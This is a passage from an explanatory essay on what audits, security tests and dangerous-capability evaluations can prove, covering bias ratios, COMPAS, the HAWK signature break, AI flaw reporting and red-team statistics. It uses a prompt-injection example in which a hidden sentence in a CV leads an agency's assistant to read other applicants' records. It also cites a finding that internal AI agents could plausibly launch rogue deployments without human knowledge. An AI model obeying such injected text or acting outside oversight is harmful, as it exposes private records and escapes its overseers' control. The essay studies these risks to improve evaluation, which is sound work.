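The same discretion makes the published results hard to generalise. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a low ratio, because fines for not publishing come to at most about $547,500 a year, while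 publishing it could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The pattern is what one would expect if employers were withholding bad results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that they were.

### Two definitions of fairness and one set of data

Better data would fix many of the problems with New York's audits, but it would not have settled the best-known dispute in the field, in which both sides used the same records and neither made a calculation error.

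COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

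Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and that the program was fair by this standard. Of the Black defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants. A judge would therefore have had about as much reason to believe a high score for a Black defendant as for a white one.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both could be right. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs for a group:

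- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of the people who reoffend whom the tool failed to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged anyway.

ProPublica's objection was about the FPR, and Northpointe's defence was about the PPV. An identity connects them:

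FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, and a group of 100 people has a base rate of 0.5. The tool flags 60% of the 50 people who will reoffend, which is 30 people. Those 30 must make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 50 people in total, 20 of them wrongly. The other 50 people in the group will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 0.40.

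In a second group of 100, the base rate is 0.3 and the tool works equally well by the same two measures. It flags 30 people, including 18 of the 30 who will reoffend, so 60% of its flags are correct and 12 are wrong. Those 12 are among the 70 people who will not reoffend, a rate of 0.17. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

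If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 while keeping its PPV at 0.6 would raise its false negative rate from 0.40 to 0.74, so the tool would miss about three-quarters of the people in that group who go on to reoffend. In the Broward County data, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for both groups would have had false positive rates of 42% and 26%. The identity therefore predicts most of the gap that ProPublica found, for an imperfect tool that is equally reliable, in Northpointe's sense, for both groups.

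The gap can still do harm. Whether the flags are equally reliable on average matters a great deal to a judge deciding how much weight to give a score, but little to a defendant who would not have reoffended and may lose their freedom because of a wrong one. Choosing between the two measures means deciding which mistakes matter most, and a larger sample would not help with that.

The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica's records showed who had been charged with a new crime, which depends on what the police noticed as well as on what people did. If the police in Broward County were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates would come from policing. The identity would still hold, because it is arithmetic on the recorded outcomes. But Northpointe's claim that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, though true of arrests,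 might then be false of crimes.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to deal with such problems before using a tool on the public. Its experiment, Smart Check, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists access to the system and its test results. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the experiment in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, published by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

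Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those it rated as worth investigating for possible errors or fraud. The developers used a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its scores, and they kept nationality, gender and age out of its inputs. In tests on past cases, an early version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The team gave some training cases more weight and others less, which largely removed the difference on the past cases.

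In 2023 the city ran a pilot on live applications. The model was biased again, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project.

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigation files, so that a correction suited to the old group overcorrected for the new one. Or the pilot may have produced too few wrong flags in each group for the difference to be stable. The published account does not establish which explanation is right, and each would need a different remedy. Either way, the test on historical data was a poor guide to how the model would treat new applicants. The same problem could affect New York's audits, many of which use weaker data and have no live trial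 to check the results.

Some of the opposition began well before the pilot and did not depend on its results. The city had consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members objected to the project itself because they did not want an algorithm to decide which people asking for help should come under suspicion, and they doubted that the system would do anything for the people it scored. The developers could respond to a finding about false positives by changing the weights, but this would not address the council's objection, which would have been just as strong if every group's error rate had been the same. Whether the objection should have prevailed is a political question, but someone who read only the bias tables would not have known about it.

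### What the agency could do with its ratio

The agency in the invented example received a simpler finding than any of these, a table of selection rates with an impact ratio of 0.70. If the table covers real applicants and few of them have missing data, it is strong evidence that people from one group are getting fewer interviews. The agency would not need to understand how the assistant works to take that evidence seriously.

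The table does not show why the rates differ. Suppose that each group has 500 applicants and the agency runs two courses. The assistant recommends 70% of applicants to the larger course and 20% of applicants to the smaller one, whatever their ethnicity. If 400 people from the first group and 220 from the second apply to the larger course, and the rest apply to the smaller one, the overall rates are exactly the 60% and 42% in the auditors' table. Retraining the assistant to treat the groups alike would achieve nothing, because it already does so within each course. The agency would do better to find out why the second group applies to the smaller course so often, or to expand that course. This is the practical reason for the requirement in *Wards Cove* to identify a specific practice.

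A ratio close to 1 would not show that the assistant chooses well, either. An assistant that chose applicants at random would recommend nearly equal shares of any two large groups, so it would do very well in a New York bias audit. To defend the assistant's choices, the agency would need evidence that recommended applicants do better on the course than rejected ones. Getting that evidence would take a separate study, and the agency would have to admit some applicants the assistant had rejected.

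## Cybersecurity assessments: showing that an attack works

Security assessors treat a single attack that other people can repeat as proof that a flaw exists, however rarely the flaw would show up in ordinary use. In the invented example, the security team therefore needed only one CV, while the fairness auditors needed hundreds of applicants to get a meaningful impact ratio.

An attacker chooses the input, so a fault can be serious even if ordinary use almost never triggers it. Suppose a login page lets in anyone who types one string of twelve lowercase letters. There are about 95 million billion possible strings, and a program trying a million every second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. People who mistype their passwords will almost certainly never type that string by accident, so a tester who measured how often the page admitted the wrong person would report a rate of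 zero, but an attacker who has learned the string gets in at the first attempt.

The attacker has to be someone the system's owner should expect. A demonstration that starts with the attacker at an administrator's unlocked computer proves very little, so an assessment begins by defining who the attacker is.

### From threat model to fix

For the agency's assistant, the threat model might describe an applicant who can use only the upload form and wants to read other people's records. The CV trick works within those limits, so it counts as a valid attack.

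An attack can also be valid within its threat model but have no practical use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. The attack assumes that someone can get the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, a 32-digit number that nobody will ever reach. Cryptographers assume such powers to learn how much security margin a cipher has left.

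Security teams have learned to run a proof of concept before believing it, because many published ones do not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that reviewers at the security company VulnCheck now accept only about 45% of the new exploits they examine on the code-sharing site GitHub, down from about 51% in recent years. The most common reason for rejection is that the files contain no exploit. Some contain only a summary, and others contain a script that checks for the flaw without exploiting it. The second most common reason is that the exploit is a fake written by AI.

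The finder then normally tells the system's maker in private, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn of the flaw.

Someone also has to rate the vulnerability's severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score comes from eight judgements. Five describe the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the owner would lose.

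The decimal point makes these scores look more exact than they are. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the American standards institute NIST, compares its analysts' judgements with those of the organisation that first scored a flaw. NVD analysts agreed with VulnCheck on 261 of 320 judgements (81.6%) across 40 flaws, according to *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026). Agreement a month earlier was 77.8%, according to *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026). In one case, VulnCheck had rated an attack as complex, but the NVD analyst found none of the conditions that would make it hard and rated it as simple.

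A flaw in a product also gets a public identifier, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-41089 is a flaw in Netlogon, a login service in Windows. Microsoft disclosed it in May 2026 with a CVSS score of 9.8 (Rapid7, 2026). The CVE number identifies the flaw but doesn't show that it is serious or that a fix exists.

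Finally, the maker changes the system and somebody runs the proof of concept again. If it fails, that route is closed, though there may be others.

### Penetration tests and control checklists

Most organisations buy this kind of evidence as a penetration test. The customer hires a team and gives it permission to attack agreed targets for an agreed time. A successful attack needs little interpretation. Rapid7, a security company, remarked that "the customer report more or less writes itself" once a tester has the access that the Netlogon flaw gives.

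Cybersecurity also relies on checking controls against a list, which produces a different kind of evidence. A control is a protective measure, such as encrypting stored records, requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping logs, or closing the accounts of staff who leave. An assessor inspects settings and documents, interviews people, and records which controls are in place. Government buyers rely heavily on such lists, for instance in FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for cloud services.

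The agency's assistant could satisfy every item on a list like this and the CV trick could still work. Encryption wouldn't protect the records, because the assistant has permission to read them, and the logs would show an authorised program doing its job. A completed checklist is good evidence that the organisation has taken the usual precautions, but it doesn't show that they would stop an attack or that the list includes the precaution that matters here.

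A penetration test has different gaps. If the team gets in, it has proved that one route exists. If it fails, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the team was to find an existing flaw in the time it had. An exploit also usually won't reveal weaknesses in controls that only matter after an attacker gets in. For example, the agency may never have tried to restore its backups, but testers can succeed without touching them.

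A checklist also lets a buyer compare two suppliers line by line, which is hard with two penetration tests by teams of different skill. The drawback, which Herley identified, is that the list only grows. An organisation needs to attack its defences to find out whether they work, but it would probably learn more from a checklist about whether it has forgotten something ordinary.

### HAWK and the two years without an attack

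In both kinds of assessment, someone eventually has to decide what to conclude when nobody has found a successful attack. A recent case in cryptography is unusually clear because experts had publicly invited attacks and the date of the answer is known.

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 NIST asked cryptographers to propose additional schemes that would resist them. One proposal, HAWK, was fast, had short signatures and needed only whole-number arithmetic.

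In December 2025, NIST asked the public mailing list to keep trying to break the proposed signature schemes and to look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025: *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). HAWK was among the nine schemes that advanced in May 2026, having come through two rounds of expert review over two years (NIST, 2026: *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*).

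The first serious claim against HAWK was wrong. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an algorithm that would recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time, so lengthening the keys would give little protection. The argument relied on four assumptions from number theory that Nelson and colleagues had not tested, and they did not claim that HAWK was broken.

Saarinen (2026) was the first to implement the algorithm, with the help of AI models, in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*. The results are in Saarinen's slides, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). A key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 trials at size 16. Between the two sizes, a quantity closely tied to the number of attempts needed grew about 360-fold, while the June claim implied growth closer to eightfold. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged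 that one of the four assumptions was faulty. Anyone who had accepted the argument without testing it would have rejected HAWK because of that faulty assumption.

On 28 July Anthropic published a working attack on HAWK. One of its researchers, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, had set the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to work on the scheme. The model found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about it privately in June.

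The target was HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had released for people to attack. The attack recovers its key in about 2³⁸ steps, roughly 67 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ or so previously thought necessary. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. NIST's reference software accepts messages signed with the recovered key as genuine, so a sceptic can check the result without following the mathematics. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day.

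The attack roughly halves the size of the mathematical problem an attacker has to solve to break HAWK, so the designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the original security. They judged that this would make HAWK uncompetitive. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is easy to misread because the exponent in the number of operations needed falls by less than half. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that this number falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, which lowers the exponents by 28% and 37%.

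Attacking either of those larger versions, which are the ones proposed for use, would still take far too much computation. The running code proves the flaw in the small version, and a mathematical argument extends that finding to the larger ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), thought the small demonstration was enough to show the weakness, and the designers evidently agreed.

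Checking a result takes much longer without a running attack. Mythos Preview found the AES result in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green still doubts that the speedup is certain, because nobody can carry out the whole attack and time it.

Two years without a successful attack had shown that HAWK had no weakness obvious enough for the people who looked to find and publish. This is some evidence of security, since SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop, and HAWK was clearly stronger than that.

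No one had shown that HAWK lacked the symmetry. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK. NIST's May report, which a reply to the announcement quoted, named "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge for HAWK. Green points out that the attack mostly combines tools that specialists already knew, and that too few people have worked on problems of this kind for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The attack seems to have gone unfound for so long more because few people had searched thoroughly than because the problem was very hard.

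The lack of a published attack also lost much of its value as evidence when searching for attacks became easier. Two years without one showed that human experts had not published an attack between 2024 and 2026, but not whether a tool they did not have could find one. AES has a far better record, having been a standard since 2001 and drawn more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. But even that record covers only published attacks, so it would not change if someone found a flaw and kept it secret.

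### How few flaws attackers use

A working attack shows that a flaw exists, but not whether it matters. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of the year's CVEs passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

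Attackers exploit flaws that AI helped to find at about the same rate. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, according to a half-year report by VulnCheck (2026). Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in software. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers were known to have exploited one of those.

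A published exploit does not mean that an attack will follow. VulnCheck's annual report (2026) found exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, though much of the AI-written exploit code did not work. Attackers had used about 1% of all the flaws numbered that year by the end of December.

A high CVSS score is a limited guide to which flaws attackers will exploit, because the base score leaves out whether anyone wants to attack and whether a particular organisation is exposed. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact to decide what to fix first. Sometimes the potential damage is enough to make a flaw a priority. When Microsoft published the Netlogon flaw alongside 136 others, it knew of no attacks using any of them. Rapid7 still urged organisations to put Netlogon first, because the flaw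 gives an attacker the highest privileges on the server that manages a network's logins.

The 1.4% is also uncertain because counts of exploited flaws differ. VulnCheck counted 422 of 2025's new flaws as exploited, according to CyberScoop, while Google's researchers counted 127 for the same year. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's count had already reached 141 by the end of August 2026. The denominator also changes, since more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which accounts for some of the growth in published records. Largely for this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones.

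The percentage also doesn't measure how safe it would be to leave a flaw unfixed. Some of the other 98.6% were probably not exploited only because defenders fixed them in time, and some attacks go unnoticed. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to turn published fixes into attacks, so an unexploited flaw may become more dangerous when its fix is published.

### Where the norm strains on AI models

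The rule that one working attack proves a flaw comes from testing software that does the same thing each time it receives the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next.

Suppose that the hidden sentence in the CV works on 3% of attempts. Staff who try the security team's example twice will probably see it fail both times and may dismiss the report. If an attacker can submit 100 CVs and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If the agency accepts only one CV from each person, a lone attacker has a 3% chance. The success rate of an attack on a model therefore means little unless the threat model specifies how many attempts the attacker gets.

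Chance also affects cryptographic attacks, and the running time of the HAWK attack is an average. But cryptographers can usually calculate how the odds change as the keys get longer. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a prompt used to attack a language model, and the prompt's success rate may change whenever the developer updates the model. If the prompt fails a few times after an attempted fix, the failures could be due to luck.

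It is also harder to say what counts as a flaw in an AI system. HAWK's designers claimed a set of extra security properties in their specification, and *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim for HAWK exactly as specified. Both sides had the same specification, so the only question was whether the scheme met it.

No developer can list everything a general-purpose chatbot should not do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policy is therefore hard to avoid, but it means that two people can see the same output and disagree about whether anything went wrong. A reproducible demonstration won't settle that disagreement. Even a single company may handle different kinds of report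 separately. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no single one of them is the mistake. The assistant's developer might train the model to ignore the sentence in the CV, or add a filter that blocks it. The original proof of concept would then fail, but a differently worded sentence might still succeed. The agency would do better to change the system around the model so that the assistant cannot open other applicants' records while reading a CV.

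Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would also have left the cause, the symmetry, in place. But cryptographers could have estimated how much more computation an attack would then need, while a developer who retrains a model has no comparable estimate.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Software security has had decades to develop ways of getting a proof of concept from the person who finds a flaw to the people who can fix it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others published a paper on flaw disclosure for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people use for many different tasks. *FLARE-AI* says that this paper found reporting neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations, and favoured a broad definition of what should be reported.

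For their 2026 paper, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One system's form had 53 fields and another's had seven. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know where to send a report, even when the developer had a reporting channel.

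The lack of coordination matters for AI because an attack that works on one company's model may also work on several others. Whoever finds it has to notify each company separately, often by filling in forms with much the same information. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to their competitors. A company can therefore fix its own model while the same flaw remains in other companies' models.

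They propose to fix this with a single open-source form, FLARE-AI, which has six required fields. The form covers both harms that have already happened and flaws that might lead to harm, and sorts them partly by whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The reporter can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once, or download it without sending it to anyone.

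Adoption is at an early stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run their own reporting channels, and bodies that coordinate software vulnerabilities, including CERT and MITRE, have started to handle AI flaws. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, and security researchers have tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Laws are also developing, but they mainly concern reports of incidents, in which harm has already occurred, so they may not cover a proof of concept that has harmed nobody. Longpre and colleagues still describe AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" software flaw reporting, and they have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

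## Dangerous-capability tests: what a clean result proves

A security assessor who succeeds has a working attack to show, but the safety team in the invented example had only a null result. How much this should reassure the agency depends mostly on how many independent attempts the team made and how likely each attempt was to detect a dangerous capability if the model had one. Such reports often leave out this information.

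### Stand-ins for an event that has not happened

Nobody has yet caused a biological catastrophe with an AI model's help, and evaluators can't stage one, so they test stand-ins. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that safety evaluations for biological risk can only measure intermediate factors, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the time someone needs to plan. It also distinguishes tests of what a model can produce from tests of whether the output is useful to anyone. A correct answer may make no difference to an attacker who could have found it online.

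The cheapest substitute for a real-world test is a set of questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September, reports a score of 0.58 on this test. The experts who took it averaged 0.221.

In an agent task, the model must complete a long piece of work using software tools. On two tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, a little above the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. In another task, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and produce new sequences that performed better. Anthropic ran this task eight times and compared the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On the prediction part, the model beat the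 90th-percentile human score.

Anthropic calls the RNA task "necessary but insufficient" as an indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. A test of a necessary skill is most informative when the model fails, because a model that can't do one essential step can't do the whole job. Mythos 5.1 passed, so this test can no longer rule out the broader ability, but passing doesn't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The company concluded, largely from expert judgement, that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one.

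### An uplift trial with nine successes

Uplift trials come closer to the feared event because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

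Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it by about 160%, so the result doesn't show that they were useless. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

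In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also broke four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The trial therefore gives some evidence of modest help, and fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that summer.

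One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this explanation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the lab work may have been as high as 41%.

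In the transcripts, models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's result became weaker evidence when the tools improved, as did HAWK's two years without a published attack.

Computer-based uplift studies are easier to repeat for each new model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 novices without a scientific background and 47 with one, and used benchmarks that included the Virology Capabilities Test. This design can show whether a model helps people answer questions or write code, but it does not test laboratory work.

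### What zero failures in *n* trials shows

In many safety tests, an evaluator sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts how often it helps. Suppose the model helps with a share *p* of such requests, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that it doesn't help with a given request is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it helps with none of *n* requests, a clean result, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the largest *p* that would still produce a clean sheet at least 5% of the time. To find it, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

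*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Doctors use the same "rule of three" to interpret trials in which no patient had a bad reaction.

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of 3/520, or about 0.58%. At that rate, it would fail on about 58 of every 10,000 such requests it received in a day. To exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent requests without a failure.

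The upper bound shows which rates the test has failed to exclude. For someone who has to choose between two views of a model, the likelihood ratio is more useful. Call the failure rate *p₁* if the model is risky and *p₀* if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is then:

[(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)]ⁿ

The evidence from a clean result depends on a ratio: the probability that a risky model would produce it, divided by the probability that an acceptable model would. A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable model, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a company that says it has halved a failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On 520 requests, a model with the old rate would have no failures 59% of the time and a model with the new rate 77% of the time, so the ratio is 59/77,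 or about 0.77. An official who gave the old rate a 50% chance before the test should still give it about 44% afterwards.

Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Such companies may benefit from the paper's conclusion that skilled attacks can provide much more evidence than fixed lists of requests. But anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, and Kaur claims no new mathematics.

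### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

It is tempting to conclude that clean results are nearly worthless and that one failure always counts for more. Kaur shows that this depends on how common the harm is. If the evaluator sees exactly one failure in *n* trials, the likelihood ratio is (*p₁*/*p₀*) × [(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)]ⁿ⁻¹. This table compares the two results for 520 requests, always assuming that the risky model fails twice as often as the acceptable one:

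| Risky model's failure rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean sheet | Likelihood ratio of one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

For a harm rate of 1 in 500, a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure. It cuts the odds that the model is the risky one by about 40%, while a failure raises them by only 19%. The two are equally strong at about 1 in 750, and a failure is stronger at 1 in 1,000 and below. A longer test list moves the point of equal strength towards rarer harms.

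In the top row, even a single failure favours the conclusion that the model is acceptable, because a risky model would have failed about five times in 520 requests. Kaur is right that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at this rate, but both results favour the same conclusion.

So ordinary test sets work well for common failures. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, the OpenAI model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, a problem large enough to notice without thousands of prompts. Rare failures require many more tests. Cutting the odds of the risky model tenfold takes 458 clean requests if it fails 1 time in 100, but about 460,000 if it fails 1 time in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit and argues that companies should use other kinds of evidence for any harm too rare to test within it.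 Nobody has measured the rates of catastrophic harms, so we don't know which ones are that rare.

### How often it happens and whether it can be made to happen

All these figures concern how often a model fails. A security assessor usually wants to know whether anyone can make it fail, and one successful attempt is much stronger evidence of that. If a testing procedure raises a false alarm 1 time in 20, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of "this model can do it". No failure in the table has a ratio above 2. Kaur warns against treating these numbers as rival measurements of the same thing.

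Much of the disagreement between safety evaluators and security assessors comes from this difference. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 520 requests. An evaluator measuring how often this happens may reasonably see this rate as a sign that the model is fairly safe, as in the table's top row. A security assessor who can reproduce that one response has a finding to report, for the same reason that the login page with one secret string was unsafe.

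How much a failure rate matters depends on the threat. The rate on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence of what a weapon-maker could eventually obtain by trying many wordings. If the concern is a model that does something harmful by itself during ordinary work, the failure rate matters a great deal, and so does the amount of use. A model that goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks and handles ten million tasks a day will go wrong about 100 times a day. Catastrophic-risk evaluators study both threats, so readers can't tell which one a report is about if its only finding is "we found no harmful outputs".

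### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test sets often contain many requests written from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 requests then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to about 2%.

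It can be hard to tell what a company has counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a bad answer. Trials with human attackers can also be miscounted. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

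The trials also have to resemble the real situation. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second test set with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This difference matters less for weapons tests, because the real requests came from ordinary users and attackers may well write more like the test sets. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do. But a clean result on one kind of request sets no limit on failures with another kind unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

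Anthropic has similar doubts about one of its own biology tests, in which a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. This low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

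Elicitation is harder to judge from outside. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score poorly on tasks it is able to do, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version meant not to refuse them. Even that version refused or performed below its ability on a small fraction of tasks. Scores also depend on resources. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of the RNA task when Anthropic raised the limit on tool use from two hours to 24, doubled the token budget, and supplied eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts. A null result from the shorter version would not have ruled out success in the longer one.

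A clean public record may also depend on what was made public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation institute METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. Every company could leave the pilot silently before it agreed to any disclosure. The lack of a bad report about some other company is therefore weak evidence, much like a missing bias audit in New York.

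### Models that recognise a test

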